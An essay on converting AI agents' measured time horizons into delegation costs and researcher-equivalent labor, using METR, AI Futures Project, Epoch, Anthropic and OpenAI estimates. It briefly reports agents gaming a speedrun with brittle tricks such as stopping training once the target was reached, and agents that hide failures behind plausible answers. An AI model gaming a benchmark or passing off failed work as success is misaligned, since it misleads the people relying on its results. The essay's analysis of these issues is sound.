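METR uses 50% for a statistical reason. In a logistic model, the information that one run provides about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. That product is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0099 at 99%, so a run at the 99% level provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one at the 50% level. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, and that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. In the same note, METR describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

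The 80% horizon has nevertheless become a common alternative, used by the International AI Safety Report 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the Forecasting Research Institute. It partly addresses an objection from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, that a 50% measure leaves out reliable performance. But a stricter threshold isn't necessarily more realistic. At the example's prices, 80% is right for a user who loses $2,800 on each failed 8-hour attempt, while for a user who loses $400 it rules out tasks that would save money.

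#### The requirement for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, needs a threshold for a different purpose: predicting when AI will become an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's forecasts express the requirement for reaching that point as an 80% horizon.

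The reasoning behind 80% comes from an earlier forecast. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) argued that an AI with skills as well-rounded as those of a company's human staff would need a success rate somewhat below 50%, because METR's task lengths come only from people who succeeded, and equally skilled people given exactly that long would often fail. Current AI systems are much less well-rounded. One that succeeds on 40% of tasks within a human's time and budget might reach only 45% to 50% with ten times as long. For such a system, Lifland and Jurkovic thought the threshold might have to be 90% or more. They expected an AI that could replace human coders to be more well-rounded than that, and settled on 80%, partly because METR already published 80% horizons.

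This argument rests on tasks the AI can't complete however often it tries, not on the damage that failures do. A company that has laid off its engineers has no human fallback for those tasks, so the break-even formula doesn't include their cost. Uneven skills are a good reason to use a high threshold for judging whether AI can replace a whole staff, but a much weaker reason when people can take over the tasks it fails.

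Lifland and Jurkovic did not model their uncertainty about the 80% success threshold, because a change in required reliability can also be expressed as a change in required task length. On the example's curve, an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-year tasks succeeds on 50% of five-year tasks, so either requirement implies the other.

The forecasters disagree widely about how long the horizon must be. In the April update, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Eli Lifland's median is 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland attributes the gap mostly to Kokotajlo's views that a lower success rate would be enough and that the tasks an automated coder must do are shorter. Yet replacing one year with 125 moves the forecast by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029.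 Going from one year to 125 is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. The forecast moves less because doublings speed up in the model. If they don't, the choice of reliability matters much more to the date.

Kokotajlo also defines the horizon without a fixed success rate. In a footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he describes it as the task length at which a buyer is better off hiring a human for much longer tasks and using the model for much shorter ones. This is the break-even length in the table above. By this definition, the agent in the example has a horizon of 17.8 hours if its failures do no further damage, and 1.6 hours if each failure costs the user 7/3 of the human price.

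#### When 99% is necessary

Ord calls 99% reliability "necessary for much useful work" but considers the time horizon at that level deeply uncertain. At the example's prices, an 8-hour task needs a 99% success rate only if the average failed attempt does $78,800 of damage. If the check misses one failure in ten, each wrong result that passes would have to do $788,000 of damage, and few day-long research tasks carry that much risk.

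But a high threshold can also come from the cost of checking. If checking an attempt takes 85% as long as doing the task, and runs are priced as in the example, p* is 98% even when failures do no damage. This fits METR's description of the tasks that need 98% or more as both reliability-critical and hard to verify.

The reliability of an attempt differs from the reliability of the results a user accepts. If an agent succeeds half the time and a check misses 1% of its failures, 99% of the accepted results are correct. A user who needs 99% of results to be correct therefore doesn't always need a 99% reliable agent. They do need one when the agent's work takes effect before anyone can check it, as when it makes changes directly to a running system. Ord is right about such work, and about work that is nearly as expensive to check as to do.

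A further complication is that people make mistakes too. The discussion of *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper* raises the point that human accuracy may be below 99%, or even below 80%, on some of these tasks. The formula so far assumes a person who is always right. Suppose instead that a person's result is wrong with probability *u*, and that each such error does the same average damage *L*. Leaving aside the cost of redoing the person's work, the break-even success rate becomes

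p* = (c + v + L) / (wt + (1 + u)L)

As *L* grows, this approaches 1/(1 + u) instead of 1. If people are wrong one time in ten, the threshold never exceeds 91%, however much damage an error does. Anyone who demands 99% success from an agent should therefore first check how often the people it would replace get the same task right.

METR points out in its note on alternative measures of agent capability that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. The break-even formula doesn't produce this effect by itself. With one attempt and human fallback, a five-point gain is worth 0.05 × (wt + L) at any starting reliability, which is $60 for the 8-hour task when *L* is zero. With unlimited retries, going from 40% to 45% saves $111 per completed task, while going from 95% to 100% saves only $21. The last step is valuable because a user who knows the agent is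 always right can stop checking its work, which saves another $240. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the user can stop checking only if the remaining errors are cheap enough to ignore.

### How failure losses differ between research tasks

Losses from failed research range from very small to very large. Many exploratory runs fail obviously, such as when the code crashes or the model doesn't learn, and the user loses the price of the run and a little time. But a wrong result that passes the check can waste all the work colleagues build on it.

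The next table illustrates some cases with invented values. It uses the example's prices for running and checking the agent, and the same assumed damage *D* from a wrong result at every task length.

| Use of the result | *D* | *f* | *L* | Break-even success rate at 8 hours | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory run whose failure is obvious | Any | 0 | $0 | 33% | 17.8 hours |
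| Plot for an internal discussion | $500 | 10% | $50 | 36% | 16.7 hours |
| Finding that two colleagues build on for a week | $12,000 | 10% | $1,200 | 67% | None |
| The same finding, with a better check | $12,000 | 2% | $240 | 44% | 12 hours |
| Data for a $1 million training run | $1,000,000 | 1% | $10,000 | 93% | None |

The $12,000 is the cost of the two colleagues' time, 80 hours at $150 an hour. With the ordinary check, the agent isn't worth using for this finding, however short the task. If a better check lets through only one failure in fifty at the same price, the user can delegate tasks of up to 12 hours. This could happen if the laboratory already has a held-out dataset on which a false finding would usually fail. A better check usually costs more, which reduces the gain.

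For the training run, a check that misses one failure in a hundred is far from adequate, because it would have to miss fewer than about one in 1,800 to bring *L* below the $565 ceiling. A laboratory that wants to use agents here would do better to reduce *D*, for example by training a small model on the data first. If the small run exposes most errors, most of them would cost a few thousand dollars instead of a million.

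How an agent fails matters as much as how often it fails. Suppose two agents each succeed on half of 8-hour tasks, but one always submits a plausible answer and the other admits 90% of its failures. For the $12,000 finding, if the check misses 10% of the failures an agent doesn't admit, *L* is $1,200 for the first agent and $120 for the second. The first would need a 67% success rate to be worth using, while the second needs only 39%, so it is already worth using. A time horizon can't distinguish them because METR's suite scores both kinds of failure as zero. METR makes a similar point in its note on alternative measures: an evaluation of agents that can decline to answer has to cover both how often they are correct and how many tasks they attempt.

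Some research failures cause large losses even though nobody builds on them. If an agent tests a good idea with a bug in the code and reports that it doesn't work, the user may drop the idea. The user may never discover the mistake, because no later experiment will contradict the result. The loss is whatever the idea would have been worth, perhaps nothing in most cases and a great deal in a few. A laboratory that uses agents to screen ideas should therefore not treat every negative result as a minor loss. It could rerun a sample of the negative results, just as it would check a sample of the positive ones.

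Losses this uneven are hard to estimate, but the cost formula is linear in *L*, so only the average loss matters. If one failure in ten does $10,000 of damage and the others do none, *L* is $1,000. A user who instead enters the typical loss of zero will delegate far too much.

### When a single threshold is good enough

A threshold shows the task length at which delegation stops saving money, but not how much it saves on shorter tasks. In the example with *L* at zero, one attempt with human fallback saves $79 per hour of task length on one-hour tasks, $25 on 8-hour tasks and $3 on 16-hour tasks. All three lengths are below the 17.8-hour limit, so a user who applies only the threshold would treat them alike. To work out the savings on a mix of tasks, we need the success rate at each length and the failure loss for each kind of task. If a user has enough data to fit a success curve, it makes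 sense to use the whole curve.

Wrongly following the 50% horizon can also lose more money than wrongly following the 80% horizon. A user who follows the 80% horizon and keeps an 8-hour task for the researcher, although a failure would have done no damage, forgoes a saving of $200. A user who follows the 50% horizon and gives the task to the AI when a failure would cost $2,800 faces an expected cost of 400 + 0.5 × (1,200 + 2,800) = $2,400, which is twice the researcher's price of $1,200. If the two losses seem equally likely, the researcher is the better choice.

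One threshold is enough for comparing models or following a trend if the slope of the success curve stays roughly the same, because all horizons then grow by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212 days, and METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability. The 50% threshold is the better choice for this purpose because METR can estimate that horizon most precisely.

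A single threshold also works for deciding what to delegate if the tasks are similar and all the costs rise in proportion to task length. The user can then calculate p* once and convert it into a maximum length:

t* = h · ((1 − p*) / p*)^(ln 2/β)

With a p* of 67%, the example's 8-hour horizon gives 3.6 hours.

The formula also helps to interpret a rule of thumb from David Rein of METR. He told Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that with a 40-hour horizon it seemed at least plausible that people could efficiently delegate weeks of work to AI systems. At the example's prices and slope, a 40-hour horizon gives a limit of 89 hours, a little over two working weeks, if failures do no further damage. If each failure adds a cost equal to that of having a human do the task, the limit is 18 hours. Rein's rule therefore fits work whose failures are easy to spot and add little cost. He added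 that he had become less confident in it after a METR experiment in which software developers badly misjudged how much AI was speeding them up.

The longest task worth delegating can grow more slowly than the horizon. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labor. Suppose the horizon in the example doubles to 16 hours while the failure loss rises from a third of the human cost to two thirds. The break-even success rate then rises from 50% to 60%, and the longest task worth delegating increases only from 8 hours to 10.

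Applying the right threshold to a curve from the wrong kind of task can cause a larger error than confusing 50% with 80%. The 80% horizon is about one fifth as long as the 50% horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. For visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Easy verification also lowers *v* and *f*, which reduces the success rate the agent needs.

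No shortcut works when p* is well above 90%, because the answer depends on a part of the curve that METR can't measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. A laboratory that calculates a p* of 98% would have to either run a test of that size on its own tasks or improve its checks until a lower success rate is enough.

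## From cost per task to researcher-equivalents

The break-even success rate determines whether a laboratory should delegate a single task. To decide how many people to hire, the laboratory also needs to know how much labor its agents supply across all its work. In the invented example, if failures do no further damage, agents let the laboratory produce about 1.6 times as much research for the same money, or about 2.2 times as much with the same hours of human work.

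### The effective labor rate

With independent retries, the cost per completed task divided by task length gives the effective labor rate:

(c + v + (1 − p)L) / (pt)

This rate is in dollars per hour of human-equivalent work, so a laboratory can compare it with *w*, the researcher's hourly cost. Delegation saves money when the rate is below *w*, and it equals *w* at the break-even success rate. The table gives the rate in the example when *L* is zero.

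| Task length | Success rate | Effective labor rate | Checking time per hour of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 77% | $65 | 16 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50% | $100 | 24 minutes |
| 32 hours | 23% | $216 | 52 minutes |

The agent costs less than a $150-per-hour researcher on 2-hour and 8-hour tasks but more on 32-hour tasks. The last column is based on the checking cost of $30 per hour of task length, which pays for 12 minutes of a researcher's time. The user spends this time on every attempt, including failures, so delegating a 32-hour task saves only 8 minutes of human time per hour of task length.

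If each failed attempt caused a loss of a third of the human price, the rate would rise from $65 to $80 on 2-hour tasks and from $100 to $150 on 8-hour tasks. The 8-hour tasks would then no longer save any money.

### Why counting copies overstates labor

A naive estimate of AI labor multiplies the number of copies by their speed and their success rate. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 copies of the agent, and each attempts an 8-hour task in 48 minutes. Each copy then makes ten attempts in a working day, and half of them succeed. By this estimate, the laboratory has gained 100 × 10 × 0.5 = 500 researchers.

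However, checking the 1,000 daily attempts takes 1,600 hours, which is full-time work for 200 people. If the laboratory has 20 researchers who only check attempts, they get through 100 a day and find 50 correct results. The laboratory then has the output of 50 researchers, 30 more than before, but leaves 900 attempts unread each day. Doubling the number of copies or their speed would only increase the number of unread attempts.

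The gain is even smaller for 32-hour tasks. The same 20 people can check 25 attempts a day, and about six succeed. This equals the output of 23 researchers, so the agents add the equivalent of only three.

### Averaging over a mix of tasks

Real research includes tasks of many lengths. Suppose that 40% of a laboratory's research hours go to 2-hour tasks, 40% to 8-hour tasks and 20% to 32-hour tasks. The laboratory assigns each kind of task to AI or to researchers, whichever costs less, so researchers keep the 32-hour tasks. The table shows what 100 hours' worth of research then takes.

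| Task length | Hours of research | Who does the work | Cost | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 | Agents, with human checks | $2,602 | 10.4 |
| 8 hours | 40 | Agents, with human checks | $4,000 | 16.0 |
| 32 hours | 20 | Researchers | $3,000 | 20.0 |
| Total | 100 | | $9,602 | 46.4 |

Without agents, the same research would cost $15,000 and take 100 human hours. With agents, output per dollar rises by a factor of 15,000/9,602 = 1.56, and output per human hour by 100/46.4 = 2.15. The gain per human hour is larger because the agents' runs cost money but take no human time, so people spend time only on checking and on the long tasks.

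The weights have to be hours, because counting tasks would greatly overstate the agents' share of the work. In 100 hours of this research there are 20 two-hour tasks, five 8-hour tasks and less than one 32-hour task. Agents do 98% of these tasks, but the tasks they do account for only 80% of the hours.

#### When money is scarce, and when attention is

The gain per dollar applies when a laboratory can change how many people it employs but can't increase its budget. Suppose a laboratory has a weekly budget of $60,000 and ten researchers, who together work 400 hours a week. Keeping all ten would use the whole budget and leave no money for agent runs. The best use of the $60,000 is to keep about seven researchers and spend $16,500 on runs, which gives the same output as 15.6 researchers without agents.

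If the laboratory has money but can't find more qualified people, the gain per human hour applies. With agents, the ten researchers produce as much as 21.5 would alone, and the runs cost an additional $22,800 a week. The agents are worth 11.5 researcher-equivalents, compared with 5.6 under the fixed budget. Both figures are for the same agent with the same horizon, so anyone reporting researcher-equivalents needs to state which resource is scarce.

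A shortage of attention also changes which tasks are worth delegating. Let an hour of a researcher's attention be worth *a* dollars. For each hour of task length, an attempt uses $20 of computing and 0.2 hours of attention, and a success saves one hour. Delegation is worthwhile when

(20 + 0.2a) / p < a

or equivalently when *a* is greater than 20/(p − 0.2). For 8-hour tasks the limit is $67. For 32-hour tasks it is $635, so a laboratory should delegate them only if its researchers' time is worth more than four times what it pays for it. Even then, output per human hour would rise only from 2.15 to 2.29 times its original level.

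#### The limit set by undelegated work

Better agents for the 2-hour and 8-hour tasks don't reduce the 20 hours that people spend on the long tasks. Even if the shorter tasks needed no human time, 100 hours of research would still take 20 human hours, so the gain per human hour can't exceed 100/20 = 5. This is an example of Amdahl's law. In practice, checking lowers the limit further. If the agent always succeeded on the shorter tasks but people still checked every result, the checks would take 16 hours and the long tasks 20, so the gain couldn't exceed 100/36 ≈ 2.8.

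A longer horizon can raise this limit by making the long tasks worth delegating too. If the horizon is 16 hours instead of 8, the agent succeeds on 35% of 32-hour tasks, and its rate on them falls to $141, just below the researcher's. The gain per dollar rises from 1.56 to 1.82, and the gain per human hour from 2.15 to 3.03. Doubling the horizon therefore increases the laboratory's output by 16% if money is scarce and by 41% if attention is scarce.

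### What changes if the assumptions do

These gains assume that the laboratory needs the three kinds of task in fixed proportions. If it could do without long tasks, it would spend everything on 2-hour tasks, and the gain per dollar would be 2.3. Most laboratories are probably somewhere in between. If they keep spending 40%, 40% and 20% of their budget on the three kinds, and each kind has the diminishing returns that make this split optimal (a Cobb-Douglas function), the gain is 1.64. Some flexibility therefore changes the gain little, but it removes the limit of five, because cheap short tasks can partly make up for scarce long ones.

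The mix of tasks matters more. If 40% of research hours went to 32-hour tasks and 30% to each of the other two kinds, the gains would fall to 1.4 per dollar and 1.7 per human hour, with a limit of 2.5. Few laboratories have measured their mix this way, and researchers may well disagree about where one task ends and the next begins.

The assumption that retries are independent is stronger, since one failure at a task usually makes another more likely. If the laboratory makes one attempt at each task and gives every failure to a researcher, the gains are only 1.3 per dollar and 1.5 per human hour. A laboratory that hasn't measured how often second attempts succeed should use these lower values, because they depend only on average success rates and not on how failures are spread across tasks. The gains would be higher, at 1.7 per dollar and 2.3 per human hour, if users improved their instructions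 after a failure so that later attempts at 8-hour tasks succeeded 75% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a series of short tasks can't replace a long one. Suppose instead that a researcher spends four hours dividing a 32-hour task into four parts, each no harder than a typical 8-hour task. The parts cost $800 each and the planning $600, for a total of $3,800 instead of $4,800. If every long task could be divided this way, the gains would be 1.7 per dollar and 2.7 per human hour. A laboratory that is good at dividing work could therefore get more labor from the same model than its competitors do.

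### Measures that don't need a horizon

A laboratory that has tested agents on its own problems can compare costs directly, without using a time horizon. One measure for this is Erol and colleagues' frontier cost-of-pass, the average cost per problem when each is assigned to the cheapest model or human expert. By this measure, the cost of solving complex quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

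The task mix above uses the same principle but adds the cost of checking. Without that cost, the agent in the example would be cheaper than the researcher even on 32-hour tasks, and the gain per dollar would appear to be 3.4 instead of 1.6. Frontier cost-of-pass can include checking if the user adds *v* to the price of every attempt. Its main disadvantage is that it needs repeated runs on each problem and a way to score them, whereas a success curve can predict an agent's performance on tasks nobody has tried.

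#### The expenditure horizon

Many research problems have no single point of success. An engineer making a program faster, for example, can always look for another improvement. Scoring such problems as pass or fail discards most of the information about how far an agent got. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for them called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

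METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. To estimate the cost of human progress, it interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken 24 hours each on average and together cut training time by 9.8%. Combining these interviews with a language model's estimates for the other entries, METR arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so this figure includes the cost of failed human attempts, which METR's task lengths leave out.

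Six agents then started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. METR reran their solutions to remove gains that were only noise. The agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress and had an expenditure horizon of zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, $3,300, with a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a speedup of about 1%. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. METR blamed this high share on its own setup, which gave agents continuous access to 32 processors, and expected a better setup to cost less without changing the horizons much.

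The horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress. At $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR considers the $2,500 figure highly uncertain and probably too low, because it omits much of the time contributors spent thinking and the outside research they drew on. The ranking of models is more stable, though GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest price.

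#### What the agent saves

An expenditure horizon of $3,300 doesn't mean that an agent saves $3,300. At that budget a human would have achieved just as much, so the saving is zero. The saving is largest earlier, at the point where another dollar buys the same progress from either. METR calls the difference in cost at that point the human-relative expenditure saving:

Δx = max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x]

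Here *s_A(x)* is what the agent achieves with *x* dollars, and *s_H⁻¹* converts that result into what a human would have charged for it. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speedup for $500 and reaches 1.2% after spending $3,000 in total. At METR's price for human work, the 1% speedup is worth $2,500, so stopping there saves $2,000. The 1.2% speedup is worth $3,000, so continuing to that point saves nothing.

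Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup would have taken about 25 hours of human labor, costing about $3,750, so the run saved at most that amount minus the agent's own spending. The contest's maintainer also judged that only about 60% of the speedup came from changes worth merging, since the rest relied on brittle tricks such as stopping training as soon as it reached the target. Counting only the mergeable part reduces the $3,750 to $2,250. METR estimates that people have put about 1,650 hours into the contest, so one run replaces very little of the work.

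Running the agent again wouldn't double the saving. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. A second, identical robot would have nothing left to pick. For a problem like NanoGPT, the agent's labor is closer to a fixed amount per problem than to an hourly rate, so a laboratory can't multiply it by the number of copies it runs. The effective labor rate avoids this difficulty only under the assumption that there is always another task of the same kind.

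These measures also compare an agent working alone with a human working alone. A researcher who uses an agent might do better than either, and measuring that would require an experiment with people. When agents become better than humans at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR's note on alternative measures suggests the ratio of human to agent cost for the same result, which would still work. For tasks with a pass mark, this ratio is *w* divided by the effective labor rate, or 1.5 for 8-hour tasks in the example.

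### How published estimates convert AI into labor

#### Digital workers

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models produced each day by the number that would match a person's working day.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many tokens equal a day of human work. If people think at 380 words a minute, a working day equals about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as some earlier estimates did, would give only 100,000 workers. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from how a day's work is defined.

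Epoch AI restricts its estimate to tasks that AI can do, and states that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees. The estimate has no success threshold and leaves out retries, checking and losses from failure, so it in effect assumes that every attempt succeeds and needs no review.

The checking assumption matters most if the workers do research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have about 10,000 staff in total. If all of them spent their days checking 8-hour tasks at the example's rate of 1.6 hours each, they could check 50,000 a day, less than 1% of what 7 million digital workers would produce. This limit applies even if every attempt is correct, as long as people still have to check it. A more recent estimate, from October 2026 and listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, is that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model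 agents at once. Converting that number of agents into labor would again require a success rate and a checking cost.

#### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project's 80% horizon requirement for an automated coder allows for uneven skills but not for the cost of failed attempts. It specifies only a task length and a success rate, so it doesn't separately account for retries, checking or losses from failure.

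To include those costs, one could start from Daniel Kokotajlo's alternative definition of the horizon, because a buyer's choice between the model and a human already depends on all of them. The requirement would then change if checking became cheaper, even if the model stayed the same.

#### Success-adjusted productivity

Anthropic's estimates start from people's conversations with its model, Claude. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long a person would need for each task without AI, and compared this with how long the person and Claude took together. METR (2026) used the same ratio, which it called the time savings factor, in an exploratory analysis of its staff's work with coding agents.

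Such a factor describes only the tasks for which people used AI. In the example it would be 3.0, since 80 hours of delegated work take 26.4 hours to check. The laboratory's total output per human hour rises only 2.2 times. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic's estimates also leave out the time workers spend checking or refining the output. Leaving out that time would make the example's factor infinite, because checking is the only human time it counts.

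Anthropic (2026) later added success rates, again by asking Claude about transcripts, which were from November 2025. The Decoder reports that including success rates lowered the estimated effect of broad AI adoption on annual US labor productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. The adjustment uses success rates across tasks, so it doesn't require a success threshold such as 50% or 80%.

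Success rates in chat partly include retries, because a user who sees Claude go wrong can correct it within the same conversation. This may explain why success fell to 50% on tasks that take a human about 19 hours in Claude's chat application, but on 3.5-hour tasks when programs called the model directly. Users also choose their tasks, and may pick long ones that they expect to go well. Corrections may lengthen the horizon, but each one takes some of the user's attention.

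A success rate measures how often work is useful, but it doesn't include the damage from wrong results. Anyone who multiplies time savings by a success rate should also subtract the cost of the failures. In the example, a successful attempt at an 8-hour task saves $800, so multiplying by the 50% success rate gives an expected saving of $400. The true saving with one attempt and human fallback is $200, because the user also pays $400 for each failed run and its check. The success rates come from Claude's own judgment of the transcripts, and an AI judge may accept some wrong work.

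#### Effective AI researchers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They model the number of effective AI researchers as

N = K · C^γ

where *K* is the computing power that runs AI models for research, *C* is the models' capability, and *γ* determines how much capability is worth compared with more copies. To measure *C*, they take the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Older estimates put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. A model that scores one point higher on the index is then worth 16% to 35% more computing.

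Progress accelerates by itself if each point gained on the index increases research effort by enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the efficiency of training algorithms by about 1%. Raising that efficiency by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true value is probably below 9%. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

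The 15% is a threshold for research effort, not for an agent's success rate. The model has no success threshold and no terms for retries, checking or failure losses. In principle, all of these affect how much effort a more capable AI model adds, and a good measurement of that added effort would include their effects without a separate term for each.

The paper's second way of estimating the same effect is hard to reconcile with the 9%. If laboratories spend efficiently, the gain per point equals *γ* multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running models. With *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3, a gain of 9% would require a share between 30% and 60%. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the share but think it is likely still low compared with salaries and experiments. Either the engineers overestimated their gain or *γ* is out of date. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's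 authors call its calibration "very loose".

Checking makes up 60% of the cost of an attempt in the invented example, and it would also change what counts as spending on AI labor. A laboratory that doubled *K* without adding reviewers would get twice as many attempts, but no more usable results once its reviewers were fully occupied. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility when they discuss human labor as a bottleneck that would make extra capability worth less. The formula for *N* omits this limit, so *N* may greatly overstate how much research an increase in effective AI researchers would add.

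## How the calculation compares with real research work

The success curve in the invented example comes from benchmark tasks, and research seems to be harder for agents. OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October 2026, compared with 8 hours in the example. At the example's prices, an agent with that shorter horizon would be cheaper than a researcher on tasks of up to about 6 hours, instead of 18. Using the shorter horizon corrects only *p*. There is much less evidence on the cost of checking research, and almost none on the damage that wrong results do.

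### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the logistic model to nine existing benchmarks. For benchmarks with results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. For those with only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon.

Horizons for scientific questions, contest mathematics and programming were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were much shorter. If the example's agent had a horizon 40 times shorter, the low end of the gap METR found for computer use, the longest task worth delegating would fall from 17.8 hours to 27 minutes.

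The slope also varied, and on some benchmarks task length barely predicted success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, its success rate would have dropped to about 14%, assuming typical lengths of one minute and 45 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, so a laboratory can't use a task's budget as a substitute for its length.

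A flatter curve makes short tasks more expensive and long tasks cheaper. METR considers task length too weak a predictor when the slope is below 0.25. At a slope of exactly 0.25, the effective labor rate on 2-hour tasks in the example rises from $65 to $80, but the longest task worth delegating rises from 17.8 to 55 hours.

METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same domain, because benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score and developers can therefore train models on them, so *p* is probably too high. One of METR's corrections would instead make AI look better compared with humans. People succeeded on only 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, so METR divided the human times by 0.72. If researchers failed as often, the human cost *wt* would be 39% higher.

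### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

Even in software, a benchmark success may not be usable work. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches that five AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. By this measure, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

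For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests but only 8 minutes according to the maintainers. If the example's horizon shrank by the same factor, the success rate on 8-hour tasks would fall from 50% to 17%, and the cost per completed task would rise from $800 to about $2,350. METR warns that both horizons are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The agents also had only one try and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review.

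A user who relies on tests as the check can also use the same results to estimate *f*. If 60% of patches pass and half of those are good enough to merge, *p* is 30%. Of every 100 patches, 70 are not good enough to merge, and 30 of those 70 pass the tests, so *f* is 43%, far above the example's 10%. A user who has already lowered *p* to the maintainers' standard should not lower it again for rejected patches.

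The measured *p* could also be too low because, as OpenAI points out, tests written for one change may fail other correct solutions. But in a small sample of failed patches, METR found that only 1 of 27 issues had a patch that was wrongly rejected.

#### How long repairs take

A patch that maintainers reject may still save time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two large software projects 1.3 hours on average, and it passed the tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none ready to merge, mostly because they lacked tests or documentation or broke the project's formatting rules. However, METR estimated that a person could fix each one in 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests.

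The formulas so far assume that a person redoes a failed task from scratch. If a repair instead takes a share *ρ* of the human time, one attempt followed by any necessary repair costs

c + v + (1 − p) · ρ · wt

In the example, *c* + *v* is a third of *wt*, so delegating saves money at any success rate as long as *ρ* is below two thirds. METR's 42 minutes is 54% of 1.3 hours, which is below that limit. At the example's prices, delegating to an agent that never produced a usable result would therefore still cost about 13% less than having the researcher do the whole task.

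This result depends on rough estimates for short tasks. METR's reviewers could compare each patch with the finished human version, which a user wouldn't have, and they hadn't written the originals. Repairs may also be harder in research. Adding documentation to a working program takes a few minutes, but if an agent has trained a model on contaminated data, the user may have to rerun the whole experiment.

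### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published the nearest thing to a success curve for research. For its September 2026 report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks set by its research staff, and how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The table shows these shares and what they imply at the example's prices if retries are independent and failures do no further damage.

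| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success rate, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Effective labor rate, 2–4 hour tasks | $217 an hour | $109 an hour |
| Effective labor rate, 4–8 hour tasks | $385 an hour | $143 an hour |
| Implied slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
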